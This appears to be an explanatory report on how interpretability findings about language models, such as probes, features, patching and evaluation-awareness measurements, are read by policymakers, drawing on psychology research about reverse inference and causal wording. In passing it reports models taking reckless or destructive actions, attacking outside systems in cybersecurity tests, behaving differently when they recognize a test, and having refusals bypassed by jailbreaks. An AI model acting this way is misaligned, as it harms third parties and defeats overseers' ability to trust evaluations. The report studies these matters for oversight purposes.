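# Communicating the confidence of interpretability findings to policymakers and lab leadership

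## What an interpretability finding is and who acts on it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, turns text into numbers, performs a long series of calculations on them and turns the result back into text. The rules for those calculations come from training, which adjusts billions of internal settings until the model predicts text well. Because nobody writes these rules by hand, the people who built a model cannot find out why it gave a particular answer by reading its code, so interpretability researchers study the numbers inside it instead.

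An interpretability finding is a stated result about what happens inside a model, as opposed to what the model outputs. If a coding agent deletes a file, the deletion is output, and an interpretability finding might be that an internal pattern which usually accompanies rule-breaking was active at the time. The chain of thought, the working text that many models write before they answer, is also output. Safety teams read it closely and it can be mistaken for a view of the model's internals, but it may not match the computation behind the answer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safety that OpenAI published with its model Astra, gives an example. OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else in its chain of thought. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then gave the correct answer.

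### Four kinds of result

Interpretability findings are based on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. Activations change with every prompt, unlike the model's settings, or parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers, often thousands of them. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), written for policymakers by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the usual working assumption that the direction represents a meaning, such as sarcasm, and the length represents how strong it is. ARI adds that it is uncertain whether a model's activations really divide into basic concepts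 like this.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to identify a concept from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations encode the language of a text. She runs two thousand sentences through the model, half French and half English, and saves the activation vector **a** for each sentence at one layer. A computer then searches for weights **w** and a constant *b* such that **w** · **a** + *b* is positive for French and negative for English. She tests the formula on sentences not used in the search. If it sorts 98 per cent of them correctly, she can report that the activations at this layer contain information about the text's language. This result does not show whether the model uses that information.

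A *feature* is a direction in a model's activations that has a human-readable name. Researchers often find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

**a** ≈ **c** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Here **c** is a constant, the **d**'s are the directions, and each *f* measures how strongly its direction is present. For any one token, nearly all the *f*'s are zero, which is what "sparse" means. When a feature's *f* is well above zero, researchers call the feature active.

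This procedure doesn't name the directions, so someone collects the texts on which a direction is most active, looks for what they have in common and writes down a label. ARI describes a famous success, a feature that Anthropic's researchers found to be active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, including indirect descriptions and text in other languages, but calls it an outlier. Another feature was messier. Its finders labelled it "word starts with the letter S" because it was active on *stream*, *send* and *store*, but then found that it very often stayed inactive on *short*. A summary could report both features simply as active, without distinguishing the two cases.

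Researchers can learn only so much from observing activations, so they also run *interventions*, experiments that change the activations and measure the effect on the output. An *ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average value. If the model still writes fluent English but stops closing its brackets, the component was involved in closing them. *Patching* replaces activations from one run with those from another. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", then copy the activations at one layer from the Japan run into the France run and let the France run finish. If the answer changes from Paris to Tokyo, the copied activations carried the information that determined the answer.

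*Steering* pushes the activations in a chosen direction while the model writes. Each activation vector **a** becomes **a** + *α***v**, where **v** is the direction and *α* sets the strength of the push. When Anthropic's researchers boosted the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge whatever the prompt was about. The direction doesn't have to come from a sparse autoencoder. The analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) combined features with steering, and some of the directions came from contrasting the model's activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion. Steering is also rather imprecise, and ARI warns that suppressing a "toxicity" direction might mute justified confrontational language.

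### Localization and explanation

A *localization* ties a behaviour or concept to a place in the model, such as a layer, component or direction. All the procedures above can yield one. An *explanation* is an account of how and why the model produces the behaviour, and it must include what would happen if someone changed the parts involved.

A homeowner whose kitchen lights flicker pulls fuses one at a time until, at number seven, the lights go out. This is a good finding because she got it by experiment, it will hold up if she repeats it, and she can now turn off the kitchen lights. But she still doesn't know how the wiring runs or why the lights flicker. A wiring diagram would help her find out, and she could test it by disconnecting a wire and checking whether the lamps it shows on that wire go dark.

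ARI gives a similar example from inside a model. Researchers may know that a vision model has detected wheels, a metal body and windows without knowing how it combines these to judge that the object is a car. In ARI's view, methods that work with broad directions help researchers describe what a model encodes, but it is hard to use them to explain why or how that encoding governs behaviour. Tracing the process piece by piece is meant to provide that explanation, but in August 2025 ARI judged that it had succeeded mainly in narrow, controlled settings and on models smaller than the leading ones.

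This report also distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. *Likelihood* is how probable it is that a statement is true or that an event will occur, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain. *Confidence* is how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are. The same 70 per cent forecast deserves more confidence if it is based on satellite data and a well-tested weather model than on a glance out of the window.

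### The readers and what they decide

The leaders of AI laboratories decide whether a training run goes ahead, whether staff may use a new model on the company's own systems, and whether to release it and to whom. In 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal alignment review, its first, before it opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to widespread internal use on February 24. It later gave the model only to a limited set of partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The same year, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after AI agents running a cybersecurity test compromised another organization's systems. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that the company held back some larger runs for longer. Capability tests and an actual break-in drove these decisions more than interpretability did, but the decisions show how quickly a leader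 may have to weigh whatever evidence is available.

Regulators have a legal interest in the same evidence. Anthropic's compliance framework covers a Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, among other regimes, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In May 2026 OpenAI published a governance framework that explains how its practices align with both.

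Legislators and their staff decide what the law requires and what public money supports. ARI wants them to direct CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to develop standard disclosures in which companies report how well they understand their models' internals. It also suggests that they consider tax credits or procurement preferences for models with demonstrable interpretability. A law offering either would in effect pay companies for findings, so its drafters should know whether it pays for localizations or explanations.

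### Findings in the documents of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, runs to more than 300 pages, and its two-page executive summary includes an interpretability finding. The summary says that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". A legislator's aide who reads only the summary sees the word "aware" without the method, the rate or the strength of the evidence. Anthropic had described a similar result more carefully in April, writing that features indicating "some degree of awareness" were "often" active during such actions by Mythos Preview.

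Another line on the same two pages shows how much one word in a summary can matter. It put alignment risk, roughly the risk of serious harm from a model acting against its makers' intentions, at "low". On June 25, sixteen days after publication, Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the card. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, the company deliberately put the risk at "low rather than very low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The September summary gave that reason, but readers of the original June summary had to check the body of the card to discover that "low" was a mistake.

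The September card lists its analyses of model internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment. Most of that assessment involves putting the model in test situations and watching what it does. If the model behaves well because it recognizes a test, that is weak evidence about how it will act elsewhere. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they look for it in the activations because a model may not mention it in writing. The finding then reaches decision-makers indirectly, as a reason to trust the behavioural results more or less. It also affects higher-level risk claims, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases one of its "unlikely" claims about hidden misalignment on the alignment assessment.

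In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), an outside reader, examined a figure from the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural tests, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it makes. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts reached that score, against 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema found the wording too confusing to tell the true prevalence, and objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. The objection seems right. The phrase "connects to a concrete choice" suggests an explanation, and an explanation would have to include what the model would have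 done had it not taken the situation for a test.

OpenAI also measured evaluation awareness in Astra, using its chain of thought. In a simulation on some 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases, against 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran its own tests and found 41.1 per cent at one reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Only Anthropic's figure of 43 per cent is an interpretability finding, because Anthropic's judge scored readings from inside Mythos 5.2, while Apollo counted what Astra wrote. Because of this difference, and because the tasks were different, the similarity between 41.1 and 43 does not show that the two companies' models are about equally alert to tests.

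With GPT-5.6, OpenAI expanded its safeguards against cyber abuse to include classifiers that read model activations. It also reported that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' did, and that it is investigating alternatives, including activation-based monitoring. If chains of thought keep getting less informative, more of the evidence that leaders see will have to come from inside the model.

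The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran into the limits of behavioural evidence when it tested Astra for the same card. In simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly disallowed internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its chain of thought that the environment might be a simulation, and the institute reported that it was unclear how much this influenced its behaviour. An interpretability finding could help clarify this, though probably only if it amounted to an explanation. The available methods also vary between companies. ARI noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind had moved to scale back its work on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic kept investing in them.

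Whoever writes up a finding should help readers who did not hear the researchers debate it act no more boldly or timidly than the evidence warrants. It would be too bold to approve a release because a feature with "deception" in its name stayed inactive during testing, and too timid to discard a probe that reliably catches sabotage because nobody can yet explain how the sabotage comes about.

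## Why non-specialists read a location as an explanation

Most of the evidence on how non-specialists read findings about the inside of a mind comes from psychology. Since 2008, psychologists have run dozens of experiments in which ordinary readers judge claims about the brain, and a few in which they judge the wording of health headlines. Hardly any participants read about an AI model, so applying the results to interpretability takes some guesswork. But the brain claims have a form familiar from interpretability. A researcher finds that a certain place is active while a person does something, and a reader concludes that the researcher has found out why the person does it.

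### Irrelevant facts about the brain

The psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2008. They described real psychological phenomena, offered an explanation for each, and asked participants how satisfying it was. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding.

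Some versions included the claim that brain scans trace the curse of knowledge to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. The location doesn't explain why people would overestimate what others know, so it shouldn't make either explanation more satisfying.

Weisberg's group tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts, as summarized in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). Every group preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding an irrelevant statement about the brain raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations. It did not have this effect on the experts, who rated good explanations lower when the statement was included. The result for the students is a little worrying because they were already studying the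 subject.

Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* that the brain statement in the original design made the explanations longer and interrupted them in the middle, where it could hide the circularity. They moved it to the end and had 91 students each rate 18 explanations on a seven-point scale. Although it gave only an irrelevant location, the brain statement still raised ratings by 0.88 points, for good and circular explanations alike. Replacing a circular explanation with a good one raised them by only 0.70 points. Students who did better on tests of logic and reflection were no more resistant to the brain statement.

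Length probably accounts for some of this. In a study of 322 people, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that longer explanations were more satisfying (*Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, 2015). But length can't account for all of it, because when Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave another 90 students irrelevant social science statements of similar length, the brain statements still scored 0.31 points higher.

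Later replications mostly support a modest effect. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated Weisberg's experiment five times with 797 people in total and pooled the results with hers. Brain statements raised the ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57).

Väth and colleagues ran an online study with 430 people, ranging from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Adding the brain statement raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise, while experts rated bad explanations lower when it was included. Overall, ratings of good and bad explanations differed surprisingly little, and even some experts gave high marks to explanations that only repeated the result.

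The same researchers found a less tidy result in the classroom. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation from −2 to 2. Adding the brain statement lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad explanation's, from −0.04 to 0.07. The classroom study used only one item, and in the online study ratings varied about as much between phenomena as between good and bad explanations. The effect is real on average, but it doesn't reliably predict how readers will take a particular sentence.

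### Pictures of the brain

Brain research often reaches the public as a picture with a bright patch on it, and for some years many academics believed that the picture itself accounted for much of the research's persuasiveness. The idea came largely from *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008), in which 156 students read three invented news articles about brain research, one with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text alone. In one article, watching television and doing arithmetic both activated the temporal lobe, and the writer concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability. Students agreed more strongly that an article's reasoning made sense when the article included a brain image.

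In another experiment, with 128 students, the brain image also did better than a colourful map of brain activity that was harder to recognize as a brain. Finally, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to catch liars, and those who saw an image agreed more with its conclusion. The effects ranged from 0.20 to 0.40 standard deviations, which McCabe and Castel described as small to medium, but other academics cited the work as proof that brain images mislead people badly.

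Michael and colleagues wanted to build on this finding but had trouble reproducing it, and then ran ten experiments with the BBC article and 1,971 people, including students, online workers and members of the general public. When they combined their data with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26. The effect was also small in Fernandez-Duque's experiment, where adding a picture to the brain statement raised students' ratings by a further 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

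Researchers also disagree about whether readers slightly swayed by a brain image are making a mistake, though the effect turned out to be so small that the answer matters little. Farah and Hook (2013) argued in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* that readers may reasonably find a brain image persuasive because it conveys information. McCabe and Castel had anticipated this argument and maintained that their images only repeated what was in the text.

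The effect of words has held up better. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which found that neuroscience information had a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople. The effect was about 0.28 standard deviations when people rated how satisfying an explanation was or how well they understood it, but only 0.09 when they said whether they agreed with a claim. Irrelevant brain facts therefore seem to increase readers' feeling of understanding more than they change their opinions.

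For someone writing a system card, the main danger is that readers will feel they have been given an explanation. A legislator's aide who reads that a "deception" feature was active during an incident may feel that she now knows why it happened and stop asking, even if she is no surer that it happened. If the results of the brain experiments carry over, adding a colourful chart of activations would do little further harm.

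### From "active" to "happening"

The invented article about television and arithmetic contains a mistake that neuroscientists also make. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) calls it reverse inference. A researcher sees activity in a brain area that was active during a certain mental process in earlier studies, and concludes that the process is happening again. Just as a wet pavement doesn't prove it has rained, activity in the area doesn't prove the process is happening unless nothing else ever activates that area.

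In 2011, for example, *The New York Times* ran an opinion piece that used activity in the insular cortex to argue that people love their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists objected in a letter that a brain region rarely corresponds to a single mental state, and that in studies of decision making the insular cortex is more often associated with negative emotions than with positive ones.

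Reverse inference can still provide evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to work out how much. Write *X* for the process and *Z* for activity in the area. Then

P(*X* | *Z*) = P(*Z* | *X*) P(*X*) / [P(*Z* | *X*) P(*X*) + P(*Z* | not *X*) P(not *X*)]

The probability that a process is happening, given that an area is active, depends on how often the area is active when the process is happening, how often it is active otherwise, and how probable the process was before anyone looked. People who make a reverse inference tend to consider only the first of these.

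Poldrack estimated how strongly activity in Broca's area, which is known for its role in language, indicates that a task involves language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language, or 19 per cent, and in 199 of the other 2,353, or 8 per cent. Activity there is therefore about 2.3 times as common with language as without it. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and by a common convention a value below 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and above 10 is strong. A researcher who gave a task a 50 per cent chance of involving language should raise that to 69 per cent after seeing activity in Broca's area. Activity in smaller regions was stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide.

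A named feature can lead readers to the same inference. In an invented example, a laboratory has 10,000 transcripts of a model's work, and the model is deceptive in 1 per cent of them. A "deception" feature fires (is active) on 90 per cent of the deceptive transcripts and 5 per cent of the rest. The laboratory flags every transcript on which it fires.

| | Feature fires | Feature stays inactive | Total |
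|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not deceptive | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

A reader who hears that the feature catches 90 per cent of deception will probably expect a flagged transcript to be deceptive, but only 90 of the 585 flagged transcripts are, or about 15 per cent.

The feature's Bayes factor is 90 divided by 5, or 18, which is strong evidence by the convention above and far stronger than for Broca's area. Only a small share of the flagged transcripts were deceptive because deception was so rare. If the laboratory had tested the same feature on a set in which half the transcripts were deceptive, about 95 per cent of the flagged ones would have been deceptive. Researchers often build balanced test sets, like the half-French, half-English set described earlier, so an accurate test figure can still badly mislead someone who applies it to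 ordinary use.

The flag is useful for deciding what to read. A reviewer who checks the 585 flagged transcripts will find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones without opening the other 9,415. Other evidence also helps. For brain scans, Poldrack recommended combining activity with behaviour such as response times. Suppose the reviewer looks only at transcripts in which the model stated something false, and 20 per cent of those are deceptive. If the feature fires at the same rates as before, about 82 per cent of the flagged transcripts in this group will be deceptive.

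The feature's name is itself a reverse inference, drawn from the texts on which the feature was most active. The same feature might also fire when the model summarizes a crime novel or warns a user about a scam. People can also find a name satisfying in itself. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites work by Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which people preferred explanations that added an empty label for the phenomenon. Even if a feature fired on every deceptive transcript and no others, the laboratory would know only where to look, and would still have to find out why the model deceived anyone.

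### Cautious verbs

Many readers don't notice the difference between saying that the feature "is associated with" false answers and saying that it causes them, so careful wording may not prevent such conclusions.

In 2017 Adams and colleagues published four experiments on how people understand the verbs in science headlines, such as one on breastfeeding and children's behaviour. Participants rated or ranked the headlines by how causal they seemed. Scientists would distinguish between a conditional claim that one thing "might cause" another, an ambiguous statement that the two are "linked", and a plain statement of association. According to *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, a later replication study, the experiments found that readers did not consistently separate these three categories.

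A writer who swaps "associated with" for "might cause" has made a stronger claim, but many readers will take away the same message from either phrase. Fradera (2017) reported that when the researchers went back to an earlier set of news articles and counted only the exaggerations readers were likely to notice, just a fifth of the articles contained one. So writers probably waste some of the effort they spend policing these phrases, and the phrases give less protection than writers expect.

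*Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023) found that even standard correlational wording can suggest a cause. Participants who read "X is associated with Y" tended to think that Y was the cause. When the sentence instead called X "associated with an increased risk of Y", they tended to see X as the cause. If readers treat interpretability findings the same way, they would take "the deception feature is associated with false answers" to imply that giving false answers activates the feature, and "the deception feature is associated with an increased risk of false answers" to imply that the feature produces them. A laboratory could use either sentence to report the same correlation without having tested for causation in either direction.

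Researchers also tend to suggest reasons for their findings. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* gives its main finding in its title, and warns that scientists may unintentionally lead readers to a causal conclusion, because a result seems more real once someone explains why it might occur. An interpretability team that finds a correlation might add that the feature "may help the model keep track of what the user doesn't know". The team means this as a hypothesis for the next experiment, but a reader could easily take it as the explanation she was looking for.

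### Gist and detail

Numbers in the text don't necessarily correct a wrong impression. Broniatowski (2021) applied fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account, to AI systems in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST IR 8367). According to the theory, a person who sees a number stores it in several forms at once, including the exact figure and the gist, a simple statement of what the figure means to her. When she decides, she prefers the least precise form that still makes a distinction she cares about. If a weather model gives a 6.1342 per cent chance of rain, someone planning a day at the beach thinks "essentially no chance" and goes.

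Broniatowski argues that readers have both the gist and the detail but prefer to act on the gist. After a briefing, the aide may be able to repeat that 15 per cent of flagged transcripts were deceptive and still advise her legislator on the basis of "they caught it lying".

Experts use gist too, but theirs is better. Broniatowski describes several programs that sort online behaviour into malicious and harmless. One is right 52.4 per cent of the time and another 26.7 per cent. A novice ranks the second program last. A computer scientist sees that the first is hardly better than tossing a coin, and that reversing the second program's answers would make it right 73.3 per cent of the time. Similarly, a specialist who sees the table of transcripts above might think "mostly false alarms, worth a manual check", while a newcomer might think "the model deceives in 6 per cent of cases".

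The theory also suggests why non-specialists so readily read a location as an explanation, although Broniatowski doesn't discuss this case. People form a gist from what they already know, and most legislators know nothing about features but are familiar with lying. A legislator who reads that a deception feature was active is likely to understand it as she would understand that a witness was lying. Since people who lie usually have a motive, she is likely to infer one, even though the finding doesn't include one.

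Giving such a reader more detail about the mechanism may not help. Broniatowski gives the example of a driver whose "check engine" light comes on. A description of irregular fuel flow would explain the light, but the driver needs to know that the car should go to a mechanic. Broniatowski also cites experiments with AI systems. In one, people worked with a model that used only a few input variables, which made it easier to see how it reached its answers. Their predictions were no more accurate, and they may have become worse at correcting the model's mistakes because they had too much information to deal with. In another, for which he had only preliminary data, a leading method of explaining AI outputs did not make people's answers more accurate, but a more accurate AI system did.

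### How far this applies to AI models

These last experiments are the most relevant, but their participants used fairly simple prediction systems. Someone reading a system card instead has to judge whether a large language model is safe enough to release, or whether the law should allow it, and she can't check her answer afterwards against a known result.

Reverse inference follows the same rules of probability for AI models as for brains, but the numbers that go into it are uncertain. A laboratory may have a good estimate of how often a feature fires on deceptive transcripts that its staff wrote, but almost no idea how often its model is deceptive in ordinary use.

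The experiments on verbs probably carry over well to system cards too, since these use the same English as newspapers. But the headlines were about subjects such as health, where readers can easily think of causal explanations. The experiments also didn't cover the verbs that interpretability researchers favour, such as "encodes" and "represents", which may suggest causation more or less strongly than "is linked to".

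The effect of irrelevant brain facts is harder to transfer, because psychologists disagree about its cause. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues think it is specific to the brain. When they gave 96 students irrelevant statements from sciences such as genetics, physics and computer science, brain statements still did better by 0.33 points. They suggest that people regard the brain as the best explanation of anything mental. If so, a fact about a model's activations might have much less appeal. But Väth and colleagues describe a follow-up to Weisberg's study in which people preferred explanations with irrelevant information from a more basic level, across several sciences. Activations would easily count as more basic information, since they underlie a model's behaviour much as neurons underlie a person's. It seems safer to plan for the second account, especially as AI researchers talk of "neural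 networks" and give features names like "deception", which must encourage readers to think of a brain.

The participants also differed from readers of system cards, since many were students and none had anything at stake. A head of research at an AI laboratory is closer to the experts in these studies, who mostly resisted the irrelevant statements, while a legislator's aide is closer to the novices. But the experiments resemble the real situation fairly closely in one respect. Fernandez-Duque's students were told to treat the findings as solid and judge only the explanations. People outside a laboratory can rarely repeat its interpretability work, so they too have to accept the finding and decide what it explains.

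A laboratory could test this with a small experiment. It could give two groups of policy staff the same incident summary, with a sentence added for one group saying that a named feature was active, and ask both groups why the model acted as it did and what would have stopped it. If the group with the extra sentence gave more confident answers, the laboratory would know that its readers were reading a location as an explanation.

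## Deciding what kind of claim the evidence supports

Before a laboratory describes a finding to policymakers, someone should decide what kind of claim the experiment could support. This depends mostly on the method. A probe that is right 99 per cent of the time supports a different kind of claim from a patching experiment, and making the probe more accurate doesn't change that.

### Three levels of evidence

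*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should state their findings in the language of causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. It uses a scheme with three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. At the lowest level, association, a researcher observes that two things go together. At the next, intervention, she changes one thing and measures what happens to the other. At the highest, the counterfactual level, she works out what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one.

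Their running example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. Suppose a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and trains a probe on the activations **h** at one layer. If the probe works, then

P(refusal | **h**) ≠ P(refusal)

Knowing the activations changes the probability that the model refuses, so she may say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. For example, the prompts that the model refuses might mention weapons more often than the others do. An earlier layer might detect the mention of weapons, leaving a trace at her layer but causing the refusal by another route. Her probe would then predict refusals well even if nothing at her layer affected the model's answer.

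To find out, she replaces the activations with other values **h′** and compares

P(refusal | do(**h** = **h′**)) with P(refusal)

where "do" marks a value that she set herself. If refusals become more or less common, she may say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested. She still can't call it *the* refusal mechanism, or promise that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

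Suppose someone has jailbroken the model and the head of the laboratory wants to know what would have stopped the jailbreak. This is a counterfactual question about one prompt and one answer. Answering it requires evidence that a particular change to the activations would have made the model refuse on that run. That evidence wouldn't show that the same change works on other prompts.

Counterfactual evidence is hard to get. In another of Joshi and colleagues' examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher asks what it would have written if its fifth-layer activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". To find out, she has to infer everything that determined the outcome from the record of the run, replace the fifth-layer activations, and run the model forward with the other factors held fixed. Patching replaces the activations, but it doesn't specify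 what to hold fixed.

Because a language model is a program, an engineer can rerun the same prompt with different activations. If she also fixes any random choices in how the model picks its words, the rerun shows what this patch does to this run. But leaders usually ask how a model would have behaved without evaluation awareness, and the rerun shows that only if the patch removed the awareness and disturbed nothing else. Joshi and colleagues warn that a measured effect may reflect where the patch came from or how strongly the researcher applied it. They list when patching amounts to a true counterfactual among the field's open problems.

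### Choosing the verb

Joshi and colleagues also wrote a codebook that assigns methods and common verbs to levels. The table below draws on it. In this field, a *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out a task.

| Method | Level | Wording it supports | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Association | "predicts", "is decodable from" | "encodes", "represents" |
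| Recording when a feature is active | Association | "is active on", "correlates with" | "represents", "computes" |
| Patching | Intervention | "changes", "mediates", "is sufficient for" | "stores", "performs", "the circuit" |
| Ablation | Intervention | "removing it reduces" | "is necessary for", "is responsible for" |
| Steering | Intervention | "shifts", "can produce" | "controls" |
| Tests of necessity or uniqueness | Counterfactual | "is necessary for", "the circuit" | the same words applied to untested prompts or models |

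"Encodes" causes the most confusion. The codebook puts it at the counterfactual level, but a checklist in the same paper pairs it with association, and many researchers use it to mean only "is decodable from". A legislator's aide can't be expected to know which meaning is intended, so the word is best left out of a system card.

Most of the overly strong verbs describe what the model or one of its parts does. The two papers that Joshi and colleagues single out as well worded mostly describe how a method performed, which is a useful habit to copy. One reports that probes "fail to generalise", for instance. By this standard, the statement in Anthropic's June summary that Mythos 5 "is aware" its actions are transgressive is a strong claim. An association-level claim would be that features usually active on text about rule-breaking were also active while the model took these actions. An intervention-level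 claim would add what happened to the actions when researchers suppressed those features.

Choosing the right verb isn't enough by itself, because readers in the headline experiments often missed the difference between "linked to" and "might cause". But it keeps the writer from making a false statement and helps her see what she still has to spell out.

### How often papers overstate

Joshi and colleagues used the codebook in a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, published between 2021 and 2026. For each claim they compared the level of the method with the level of the wording. The wording was stronger than the method allowed in 53.5 per cent of the 185 claims they could score. Usually the wording was one level too high, typically when a paper described a patching result as "the circuit". In 12.4 per cent of the claims it was two levels too high, as when a paper reports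 a probe's success by saying that the model "encodes" something. The rate of overstatement was about 53 per cent both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

Circuit-discovery papers had the highest average rate of claims that were too strong, at 0.64, and applied papers had the lowest, at 0.35. Joshi and colleagues suggest that applied researchers have less use for words like "computes" because they judge success by how a whole system performs. However, the sample included only seven applied papers, and the 50 papers weren't chosen at random.

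The figures are also less certain than they look because language models did the annotating. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of judgments under human supervision, and seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then classified every claim independently. They agreed moderately on the level of the wording, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This was below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. When Opus 4.5 repeated the job with a fixed prompt, the rate of overstatement it found fell to 41.9 per cent, and the other six models found rates from 34.4 to 65.6 per cent. Joshi and colleagues settle on a range of 47 to 54 per cent, depending on whether conventional phrases such as "the circuit" count. The spread between annotators suggests that a third to two thirds would be a safer summary.

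The audit counted "may encode" as "encodes", and it gave a paper that announced "the circuit" in its abstract no credit for conceding later that other circuits might exist. Joshi and colleagues say the result is no evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy, and they describe one paper with overstrong wording whose results several other groups had replicated. They meant to measure what a reader skimming the abstract, such as a policymaker citing the paper, could take away. An official who copies a verb from an abstract into a briefing runs a substantial risk of repeating an overstatement.

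### Where a fact is and where to change it

"Stores" is one of the overly strong verbs. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested how useful it is to know where a model stores a fact. The claims they examined rested on *causal tracing*, a form of patching that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022.

In one example, a researcher gives a model the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", and it assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. She then adds random noise to the numbers that stand for "The Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. Finally she repeats the noisy run but puts the original activations back at a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

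tracing effect = (P<sub>restored</sub> − P<sub>noisy</sub>) / (P<sub>original</sub> − P<sub>noisy</sub>)

A value of 1 means that restoring those layers brought the answer back completely.

Averaged over many facts, the effects were largest in the early-to-middle layers, so Meng's team edited the model there. Their method, ROME, changes the parameters of one layer so that the model gives a new answer. It worked very well, and this seemed to show that ROME worked because tracing had found the right place.

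Hase and colleagues checked this one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already knew. ROME and its successor edited layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers then used ROME to insert falsehoods, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

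rewrite score = (P<sub>after</sub> − P<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>before</sub>)

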